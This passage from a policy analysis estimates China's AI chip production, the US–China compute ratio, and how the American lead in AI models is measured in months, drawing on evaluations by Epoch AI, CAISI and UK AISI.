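where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. With the same density of defects, a die of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of only 12%. By this formula, the yield would be about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 910C and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the newer Ascend 950. That is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller, though it also means less silicon to do arithmetic with.

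In September 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that the bottleneck was high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rather than either of these. They thought SMIC could make enough dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but that China would have enough HBM for only about 300,000. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and they expected CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, to make only about 2 million stacks. Their view fits with China's request in trade talks that the US relax its controls on HBM but not on lithography.

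China had also been relying on stockpiled HBM. Chinese firms acquired about 13 million foreign stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the American controls.

The SemiAnalysis forecast is therefore optimistic about Chinese logic dies and pessimistic about finished chips. Its authors wrote that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million:

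| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM, with smuggled HBM helping the stock last |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of the total avoids the HBM shortage by using slower memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed this option as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading the user's prompt, a part of inference that needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth.

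The 1.5 million chips have the arithmetic speed of 880,000 H100s, or about 350,000 B300s. That is more than four times Grunewald's figure for Huawei and at least double the IFP estimates cited by the Hudson Institute. The 950PR explains part of the difference from Grunewald, but the other Ascend chips alone would equal about 200,000 B300s, still well above Grunewald's figure. If Epoch AI is right, China's total for 2026 is probably within Grunewald's interval, but Huawei supplies most of it and legal imports only a small part.

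### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI also estimates just under 4% for 2026, or 6% at the extremes of its intervals. A fall in 2027 is plausible, because Huawei's HBM stockpile will be gone while Nvidia's output keeps growing. Epoch AI expects Huawei, with only Chinese HBM, to stay at around 1% through 2028.

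These percentages cover only one company on each side, so they are not the US–China compute ratio. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, shipped about 142,000 AI chips in 2025.

More Chinese HBM will help Huawei less than one might expect. Epoch AI splits the gap into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the arithmetic speed its chips provide per gigabyte of memory. For the Ascends that Huawei can make with Chinese HBM, the gap is:

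- in 2026, 73 × 2.7, or about 200 to 1
- in 2028, 11 × 9, or about 100 to 1

China closes most of the memory gap in those two years, but Nvidia's chips improve so much faster that the overall gap only halves. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, about 32 to 1 in 2028, so Huawei will be more competitive in inference than in training.

Epoch AI also tested a scenario in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it could get from Chinese factories, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, still only 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

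Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend 970 chip, due in late 2028, to nearly match the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024. Huawei can't make its transistors much smaller, so its longer-term plan is to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It will practise on phone chips, which are small and run cool, and first use the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030. By 2031 it wants to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process, which is more advanced than any TSMC uses today. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, with smaller transistors than Huawei's.

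The forecasts to 2028 depend heavily on how fast CXMT expands, which Epoch AI bases on estimates from SemiAnalysis. Such forecasts can go wrong, as when Huawei found a use in the 950PR for memory that the analysts had ruled out. But CXMT and Huawei would have to exceed the forecast many times over to come close to Nvidia.

### Training on Chinese chips

Several reports suggest that Chinese developers can now train large models without Nvidia. The best-documented case is LongCat 2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. Cunningham multiplies those 48 billion by the 35 trillion tokens of training data and by six, the usual number of operations per parameter per token:

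6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 FLOP

The run would take 50,000 chips about 33 days, so Meituan's account is believable. But LongCat performs well below the leading models.

The evidence for DeepSeek's V4 is weaker. DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of the training, but neither company has said whether that included the initial stage, which takes the most computing power. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham thinks that is enough to serve its users and do much of the later training. DeepSeek had earlier failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to Epoch AI.

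Cunningham also estimates what it would take to train a model like Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on Chinese chips. The final run would take about 49 days on 50,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs, or five days on the same number of Nvidia GB300s. Because the final run might be a fifth or less of the computing a new model needs, a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year. Huawei is making about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so China could support a few such projects if it reserved the chips for them.

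This makes it hard to argue that China can't train strong models without American chips, but American chips are still better for training. On paper, a GB300 does arithmetic about five times as fast as a 950DT, but Cunningham estimates that it is eight to ten times as fast at training. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents may therefore do only about as much training as 440,000 H100s.

### Electricity

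China generates more than twice as much electricity as the US. It has recently added hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity a year, much of it solar and wind, while the US has added tens.

China has far more electricity than its chips can use. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips use about 23 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts each. At that rate, all the Ascends that Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 2 gigawatts. Under optimistic assumptions, Epoch AI thinks Huawei could produce the equivalent of 18 million H100s in 2030. Even those would need about 34 gigawatts if they were no more efficient than today's 910C. The supply of chips, rather than electricity, will therefore almost certainly limit China's computing power through 2030, although some regions may run short of electricity.

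American firms could run out of power first. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and most of Nvidia's chips go to American companies. At the efficiency of a GB200, a Blackwell chip, the 2026 shipments would need about 19 gigawatts, the output of 19 large nuclear reactors. Nvidia's 2028 output, close to 100 million H100-equivalents, would need 83 gigawatts at the same efficiency. But Nvidia says its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwells, which would reduce the 2028 figure to about 15 gigawatts. Whether power limits the US before 2028 depends largely on whether Rubin chips are that efficient in ordinary use.

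A power shortage also wouldn't stop American computing power from growing, because companies can replace old chips with more efficient ones. Replacing H100s with GB200s gives about 75% more arithmetic for the same electricity. China can't easily turn spare electricity into computing power, because it would still need more chips. Chinese chips don't necessarily use more energy than American ones, either. Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per token as a GB300 in inference, while the older 910C uses three times as much as the 950DT.

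### What would shrink the ratio by 2028 and 2030

Pilz and Khan project a US–China ratio of about 8 to 1 at the end of 2026, counting computing power by user. Suppose that American firms take 70% of Nvidia's output in 2028, or 70 million H100-equivalents. China would have to add almost 9 million that year to maintain that ratio. Huawei would supply about 1 million with Chinese memory, so nearly 8 million would have to come from imports, smuggling, rental or other Chinese chipmakers. Even with the smuggled memory in Epoch AI's test, China would do little more than hold the ratio steady. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would matter in 2027, but they would equal less than 1% of what American firms add in 2028.

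Buying or renting 8 million H100-equivalents would also cost about $130 billion at the B300's price, though newer chips will provide more computing power per dollar. To bring the ratio of additions down to 4 to 1, China would need more than 17 million H100-equivalents in 2028. That could happen only if both governments allowed imports or rental on a very large scale and Chinese firms found the money.

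A slowdown in the US would change the ratio more than anything Huawei is likely to do by then. If a shortage of power or money kept American additions at their 2026 level, about 16 million H100-equivalents by the same calculation, China could keep pace by adding 2 million a year.

By 2030, Chinese factories could narrow the gap significantly. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Chinese companies produce 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. SMIC would also have to make enough logic dies to go with the memory. If American additions stayed at 70 million a year after 2028, the ratio of American to Chinese additions would fall to between 4 and 6 to 1. If American additions doubled instead, the ratio would be between 8 and 12 to 1, no better for China than it is today.

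## What a lead in months means and how it is measured

In Anthropic's first scenario, China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. This lead is the time China will need to reach a level the US already has. Most published figures for today's lead instead measure how long ago the US was at the level China has reached now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous blogger, distinguishes the two as a forward-looking gap and a backward-looking gap.

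### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

The backward-looking gap is the number of months between the release of today's best Chinese model and the earlier release of an American model that performed about as well. The forward-looking gap is the number of months from the release of today's best American model to the release of the first Chinese model that matches it. That Chinese model doesn't exist yet, so any figure for the forward-looking gap is a forecast.

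The two gaps are equal if both countries advance at the same steady pace. Suppose American models are 7 points ahead on some scale of capability and have been gaining 14 points a year. The backward-looking gap is 7 ÷ 14 years, or six months. If Chinese models also gain 14 points a year, the forward-looking gap is six months too. But if they gain only 7 points a year, it is 12 months.

The US would therefore have a 12-month lead in Anthropic's sense if Chinese developers slowed to half the American pace, even if American models were not twice as far ahead as they are now. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is a forecast, while a published figure of six or eight months for today is a historical measurement, so a reader who compares them directly may overestimate how much has to change.

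The backward-looking gap is a good guide to what Chinese models can do now, but the forward-looking gap is the better guide to how long the US will be alone in having a new capability, which a policymaker would want to know before relying on it.

### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Measuring either gap requires a way to tell whether two models are equally capable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. Given many students' answers to many questions, the method simultaneously estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI treats models as students and test tasks as questions.

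In this method, a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

If θ equals δ, the model has an even chance. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results together. It weights five domains equally (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and weights the tests within each domain equally.

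CAISI (2026) applied this to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that came out in April, and published the results in May. It expressed capability as a rating on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by

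3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 12.5 to 1, so it solves the task about 93% of the time. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 99% of the time. The same difference in capability looks much smaller on the easier task, so an easy test can make models of unequal capability seem nearly equal.

CAISI's results show this effect clearly:

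| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 96% | 96% |

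CAISI converted ratings to months by plotting each country's best models by release date and fitting a trend line for each country. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months. This lag measures how long ago US models reached DeepSeek V4's level, so GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5 has little effect on it.

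DeepSeek's own results made V4 look comparable to GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were only about two months old. The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. V4 was roughly level with the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek reported, but it fell behind on several that DeepSeek left out.

### Whether to trust the private tests

Two of the tests on which V4 did badly, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, are not public. Outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair, and CAISI belongs to one of the two rival governments. If only the nine tests in CAISI's main results counted, these two would carry about 30% of the weight, with 20% for ARC-AGI-2, the only test in its domain, and 10% for PortBench.

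CAISI keeps PortBench private so that developers can't train on its tasks, by accident or on purpose. It also says it committed to its tests in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to check that it was running the model properly.

These are good reasons, and Epoch AI's figures also put V4 about eight months behind. Using a different set of tests, Epoch AI gave V4 Pro a score of 149.2, close to GPT-5's 150. V4 did worst on the hacking puzzles, which CAISI describes as a public test.

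GLM-5.2, a second Chinese model, shows the same contrast between public and private tests. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would put it less than two months behind at its release in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, 4 points below CAISI's result for Opus 4.6. On the private PortBench, it scored 42%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6.

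One would expect this pattern if developers tune their models to well-known tests or the answers have leaked into the training data. It could also arise because PortBench is harder and weaker models fall further behind on hard tasks. CAISI's data can't show which explanation is right, but either way the public test understates the gap.

The apparent improvement from eight months to six may be partly due to a change in the tests. CAISI's list for GLM-5.2 has no test of abstract reasoning, one of the areas in which DeepSeek V4 had trailed most.

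### Epoch AI's index and its seven-month average

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also relies on item response theory, but it uses a model's overall score on each test rather than its results on single tasks. For each test, Epoch AI estimates a difficulty (the capability a model needs to score 50%) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with capability). These estimates let Epoch AI compare models that have not all taken the same tests, without deciding by hand how much each test should count. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

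Epoch AI used the index to calculate the backward-looking gap for every day from 2023 to late 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese score to date and measured how long ago the best American score was last at or below it, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

A gap calculated this way grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it shrinks. Measurements taken on the day of a strong Chinese release are therefore near the gap's lowest point, while the seven-month average includes the waits between releases. News coverage peaks on release days, so the public tends to hear the lowest figures.

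The index also shows how long past forward-looking gaps turned out to be. The following examples use Epoch AI's scores from September 2026:

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to score as high | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8 |
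| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 |

Chinese models have now matched ten American models that led the index when they came out, starting with o1-mini in September 2024. Matching them took from about four months to nine, with an average of six and a half. That average is slightly too low because it leaves out the American models that no Chinese model had matched by September. One of them, GPT-5.4 Pro, had been out for six months by then.

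GPT-4 is the only leading American model since the start of 2023 that Chinese developers took more than a year to match. By Epoch AI's count, they needed 14 months, from March 2023 to May 2024, at a time when few Chinese companies had begun to build large language models. The lasting lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic describes would be much longer than any lead recorded since then.

### Why a month is worth more than it used to be

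Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 6 ECI points a year until September 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best models have gained 14 points a year. A seven-month lead was worth 3.5 points at the old rate and is worth about 8 now. If progress speeds up again, a seven-month lead will mean an even larger gap in capability between the two countries.

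The conversion between points and months also depends on the method. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. So estimates of the same gap can differ by several months, even when they come from one organisation and use one index.

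### Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing startup, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said the American lead in advanced AI was gone. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote in "China has caught up in frontier AI" that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months.

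The day after the announcement, scaling01 set out to calculate the gap and got very different answers from different methods:

| Method | Kind of gap | Months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | backward | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | backward | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI's index, nearest American models | backward | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI's index, trend lines | backward | 6.1 |
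| Epoch AI's index, time to match Claude Mythos Preview | forward | 8.6 to 11 |

When a range is based on the nearest American models, its two ends are the ages of the models just below and just above K3. Trend lines smooth out chance variation in release dates, but they would be slow to show a real break in the trend.

The choice of index changes the measured lead by about three months. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives 58% of the weight in its index to agent tasks and short programming problems. K3 is very good at both. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5, then the best public American model, in a test of building web pages, and tied with it at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run fast. In advanced mathematics, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Epoch AI's index covers a wider range of skills and accounts for how hard each test is, so it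 is the better measure of general capability. For a company choosing a model to write software, the Artificial Analysis figure may be more relevant.

Moonshot's own results were even more favourable to K3. On the 35 tests it published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of those tests measured vision or agent tasks, and scaling01 points out that none covered cybersecurity, biology or work with very long documents.

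scaling01 had to use a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3. Epoch AI later scored it at 157.3, which still places K3 between the same two American models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. On its trend line for American models, the low end corresponds to a gap of about seven months and the high end to about three.

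K3 also shows how the gap grows between releases. It was a little over four months behind by Epoch AI's method on the day it appeared. If no better Chinese model had followed, the gap would have been six months by September and nine by early December.

### The forward-looking gap to Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model, to selected partners in April 2026. Epoch AI had no score for it, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's own version of the index and got about 161 points. The trend for the best Chinese models reaches that level in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos appeared, with a 90% band of about 9 to 14 months. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it in December 2026, after just under nine months.

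These forecasts assume that the trends continue, and they don't account for new chip controls or a breakthrough. They still seem reasonable given later data. Epoch AI has since rated both K3 and Fable 5 about two points higher than scaling01 assumed, so the gap between them has barely changed. From DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to K3, the Chinese frontier rose by about 12 points a year. If Mythos is a point better than Fable 5, as scaling01 estimated, a Chinese model would match Mythos at that rate in about January 2027, nine or ten months after Mythos was released.

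On this measure, the lead may already be close to the low end of Anthropic's range. The backward-looking gap on the same index is only about five months for K3, because Mythos was so far ahead of earlier models and this gap doesn't reflect the size of that jump.

### Cybersecurity

Government testers have examined cyber capabilities more closely than any other, and the gap they measured varies with the task. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short tasks as American models from four months earlier. It did worse in a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. UK AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models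 had caught up somewhat on the short tasks, but the gap on the network attack was still within the old range.

In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) took the larger gap on long tasks as a sign that open models can look strong without generalising as well as closed ones. Jack Clark has an interest in that conclusion because he co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. UK AISI is more cautious and treats the network attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

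A week after K3's announcement, the British and American institutes published a joint test of it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 got to step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. Asked to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

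UK AISI and CAISI plotted K3 against the American trend but did not state a lag in months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the results as consistent with UK AISI's range of four to seven months. A lag that short can coincide with the large difference in scores because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought an unusually big jump in cyber capability in April. UK AISI warned that its range did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump as quickly.

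### Why a percentage is not a time

Some well-known comparisons give the lead as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the American lead at 2.7%. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%, another record low.

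Stanford's 2.7% gap is a percentage of a rating, and ratings of this kind have no natural zero. They usually come from contests in which people choose the better of two models' answers, and only the difference between two ratings affects the odds of winning. If the leading model has a rating of 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and by the usual formula the leader would win about 56% of the contests. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave those odds unchanged but reduce the gap to 1.6%.

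Even a meaningful difference in ratings can be converted into months only if we know how fast ratings are rising. K3's score on Epoch AI's index is 3.2% below Fable 5's, a gap of about 5 points. That gap equals between four and five months of progress at today's rate, but would equal about ten months at the 2023 rate.

Another problem with measuring the lead as a percentage of test scores is that the gap shrinks as models approach the maximum score. In the example of DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5, the same two models differed in success rate by 43 percentage points on a task of medium difficulty and by 9 points on an easy one. A series like Bloomberg Intelligence's can still show the direction of change if its tests stay the same and remain hard enough, but it can't show whether the US is three months ahead or nine.

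### Unreleased models

Nearly all these measurements date a capability from a model's release. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Selected partners got it on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5, which has similar capabilities, on 9 June. The date when the US first had this level of capability therefore varies by up to three and a half months, depending on whose access counts.

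The public date is suitable for comparing what customers can buy. The internal date is better for comparing what each country's developers could use in their own research, and by that measure the American lead is probably longer than public tests suggest. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing in the US could account for about a month. He also suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models in July because of legal uncertainty. If so, that is partly why K3 narrowed the visible gap.

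Chinese developers have unreleased models too, so the actual lead is the gap between public releases plus the American release delay minus the Chinese one. There is no good public measure of the Chinese delay.

A gap in months based on test scores also leaves out what each model costs to run and how many copies a country can run. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability, on five of seven tests. UK AISI estimated that one long run of its network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. But scaling01 argues that K3 is a very large model that needs more reasoning than its American rivals to get the same result. If so, a country short of chips could run fewer copies of it.

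### Estimates in the autumn of 2026

Most estimates of the American lead published since September are between six and nine months. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, said in early October that the lead was "probably somewhere in the order of six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). At the same event, Ylli Bajraktari, who heads a think tank on technological competition, agreed that the US was ahead but described the race as increasingly "neck and neck". In November, Dan Wang estimated the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay for the Hoover Institution. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra had given the same range in July.

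*Red Lines*, a 2026 CNAS report, gives a wider range of three to 12 months. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* at the end of November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because these writers and officials probably rely in part on the same published tests, and they rarely explain whether they are looking backward or forward. By Epoch AI's record, six months would be an ordinary backward-looking gap and nine months would be a long one. But nine months is about how long scaling01's forecasts imply China needs to match Mythos Preview.

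## How more computing power turns into months of lead

The US has roughly ten times as much AI compute as China, but most estimates put its models only six to nine months ahead. The lead is this short because compute and training methods both improve so fast. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute needs less than a year to reach the rival's present level, though the rival will have improved further by then.

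### Effective compute

A model's capability depends on how much compute goes into it and on its algorithms, the methods used to design and train it. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute, so researchers can measure an improvement in algorithms by the compute it saves. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI counts a method that halves the compute needed for a given capability as a twofold gain.

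Effective compute (E) is physical compute (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms (A):

E = C × A

If a developer's compute grows fourfold in a year and its algorithms become six times as efficient, its effective compute grows 24-fold.

Those are roughly the current rates. Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The figure for algorithms comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which puts many tests on a single scale to compare models that took different tests. The paper then uses data on training compute to separate the gains due to more compute from those due to better software. Epoch AI reports the result that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

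### The lag formula

Suppose that two developers use the same algorithms, but the leader has R times as much compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year for both of them, the follower reaches the leader's present level after L years, where g^L = R. So

L = ln R ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. With R = 10 and g = 24, the lag is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Dan Wang, writing for Freedom Frequency, puts the American advantage in compute at about seven to one, which would give 7.3 months.

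The lag depends on the logarithm of R, so each doubling of R adds only 2.6 months. IFP puts the ratio of yearly additions at 31 to 1 if China gets no American chips. Even if the ratio of total stocks rose that high, the lag would be only 13 months.

In practice, the follower may also get the leader's algorithms late. If its algorithms are d years behind, the formula becomes

L = (ln R + d × ln 6) ÷ ln 24

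and gives these lags in months:

| Compute ratio | Same algorithms | Algorithms six months late | Algorithms a year late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 1 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 12.8 |
| 10 to 1 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 15.5 |
| 20 to 1 | 11.3 | 14.7 | 18.1 |
| 100 to 1 | 17.4 | 20.8 | 24.2 |

The lower end of Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is therefore achievable at today's ratio if American ideas take half a year to reach China. A lag of 24 months needs a much higher ratio, 576 to 1 if both sides have the same algorithms or 96 to 1 if China's are a year late.

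Keeping ideas from spreading for a year adds as much to the lead as multiplying the compute ratio by six. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that frontier companies often find improvements worth about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes twice as much, and occasionally ten times as much. If American developers kept a tenfold improvement to themselves, it would add 8.7 months to their lead, as much as their whole advantage in chips adds.

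### If no ideas spread at all

The follower's algorithms can lag only so far behind the leader's, because the follower can also discover them itself. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute. They measure capability by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and conclude that this length must grow in proportion to compute. They acknowledge that their experimental evidence for this is limited.

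Suppose that they are right and that Chinese developers learn nothing from American ones. China would then discover each algorithm when its compute reached the level at which the US had discovered it. Its algorithms would be exactly as late as its models, so d = L, and the formula simplifies to

L = ln R ÷ ln 4

If the US has 10 times as much compute as China, China would lag by 20 months, the time its compute takes to grow tenfold. A 24-month lag would require a ratio of only 16 to 1.

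Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months doesn't require an absurd advantage in chips, but most of it requires ideas to spread much more slowly than they seem to now. Complete isolation is unrealistic while researchers publish papers, change jobs and release open-weight models.

### Why faster progress shortens the lead

If AI progress became twice as fast, g would rise from 24 to 576, and the lag at a 10 to 1 compute advantage would fall from 8.7 months to 4.3. The US would still have ten times as much effective compute, so the shorter lag would not mean China had gained ground. The best models now gain about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, so a lag of 8.7 months is about 10 points, and a lag of 4.3 months at twice the speed would be the same.

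Slower AI progress means the same advantage gives a longer lead in months. If algorithms stopped improving everywhere and only compute kept growing, a 10 to 1 compute ratio would give a lead of 20 months, even though the difference in effective compute would be the same. Anthropic could therefore get a lead of the length it wants just because AI had slowed down.

Anthropic expects "a period of great acceleration". If both countries accelerated, a 12-month lead would be harder to reach, which is a problem for Anthropic's forecast. But a six-month lead in 2028 might then be a bigger advantage than a 12-month lead would be today. A policy target in months is therefore hard to interpret without a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

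### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a developer with more compute can stay ahead even though everyone else eventually gets the same capabilities. They write a model's performance as

p = f(i)

where i is the money spent on compute for training, and f improves over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. This has two consequences:

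- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders move ahead again.

The lag formula describes the same process. The access effect lets China reach each American capability after L years, and the performance effect is the progress American developers make in the meantime.

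The performance effect can level off. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a year's lead at that task has been worthless since. A lead in months has little value wherever last year's models are already good enough. But Pilz and colleagues point out that a tiny advantage can bring a large reward in direct contests such as financial trading.

The analysis starts by assuming that spending stays constant and that everyone gets new algorithms at the same time. Both assumptions favour the follower. But the biggest developers have increased their spending faster than the rest and have become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

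Faster growth in spending has a moderate effect on the lag. Suppose American compute starts at ten times China's and grows fourfold a year, while Chinese compute grows threefold. After two years, the ratio is about 18 to 1, and China needs 12 months to reach the American level, even with the same algorithms.

### How quickly a follower's costs fall

The sixfold annual gain in efficiency is an estimate for frontier models. A follower might do better because it is copying something that already exists. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model had needed so far to reach each level of capability. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it finds that this amount fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. An earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023, which covered only the initial stage of training, was threefold a year.

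These rates make a big difference to the lag:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag at 10 to 1, in months | Ratio needed for 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 11.1 | 144 to 1 |
| 6-fold | 8.7 | 576 to 1 |
| 16-fold | 6.6 | 4,096 to 1 |
| 60-fold | 5.0 | 57,600 to 1 |

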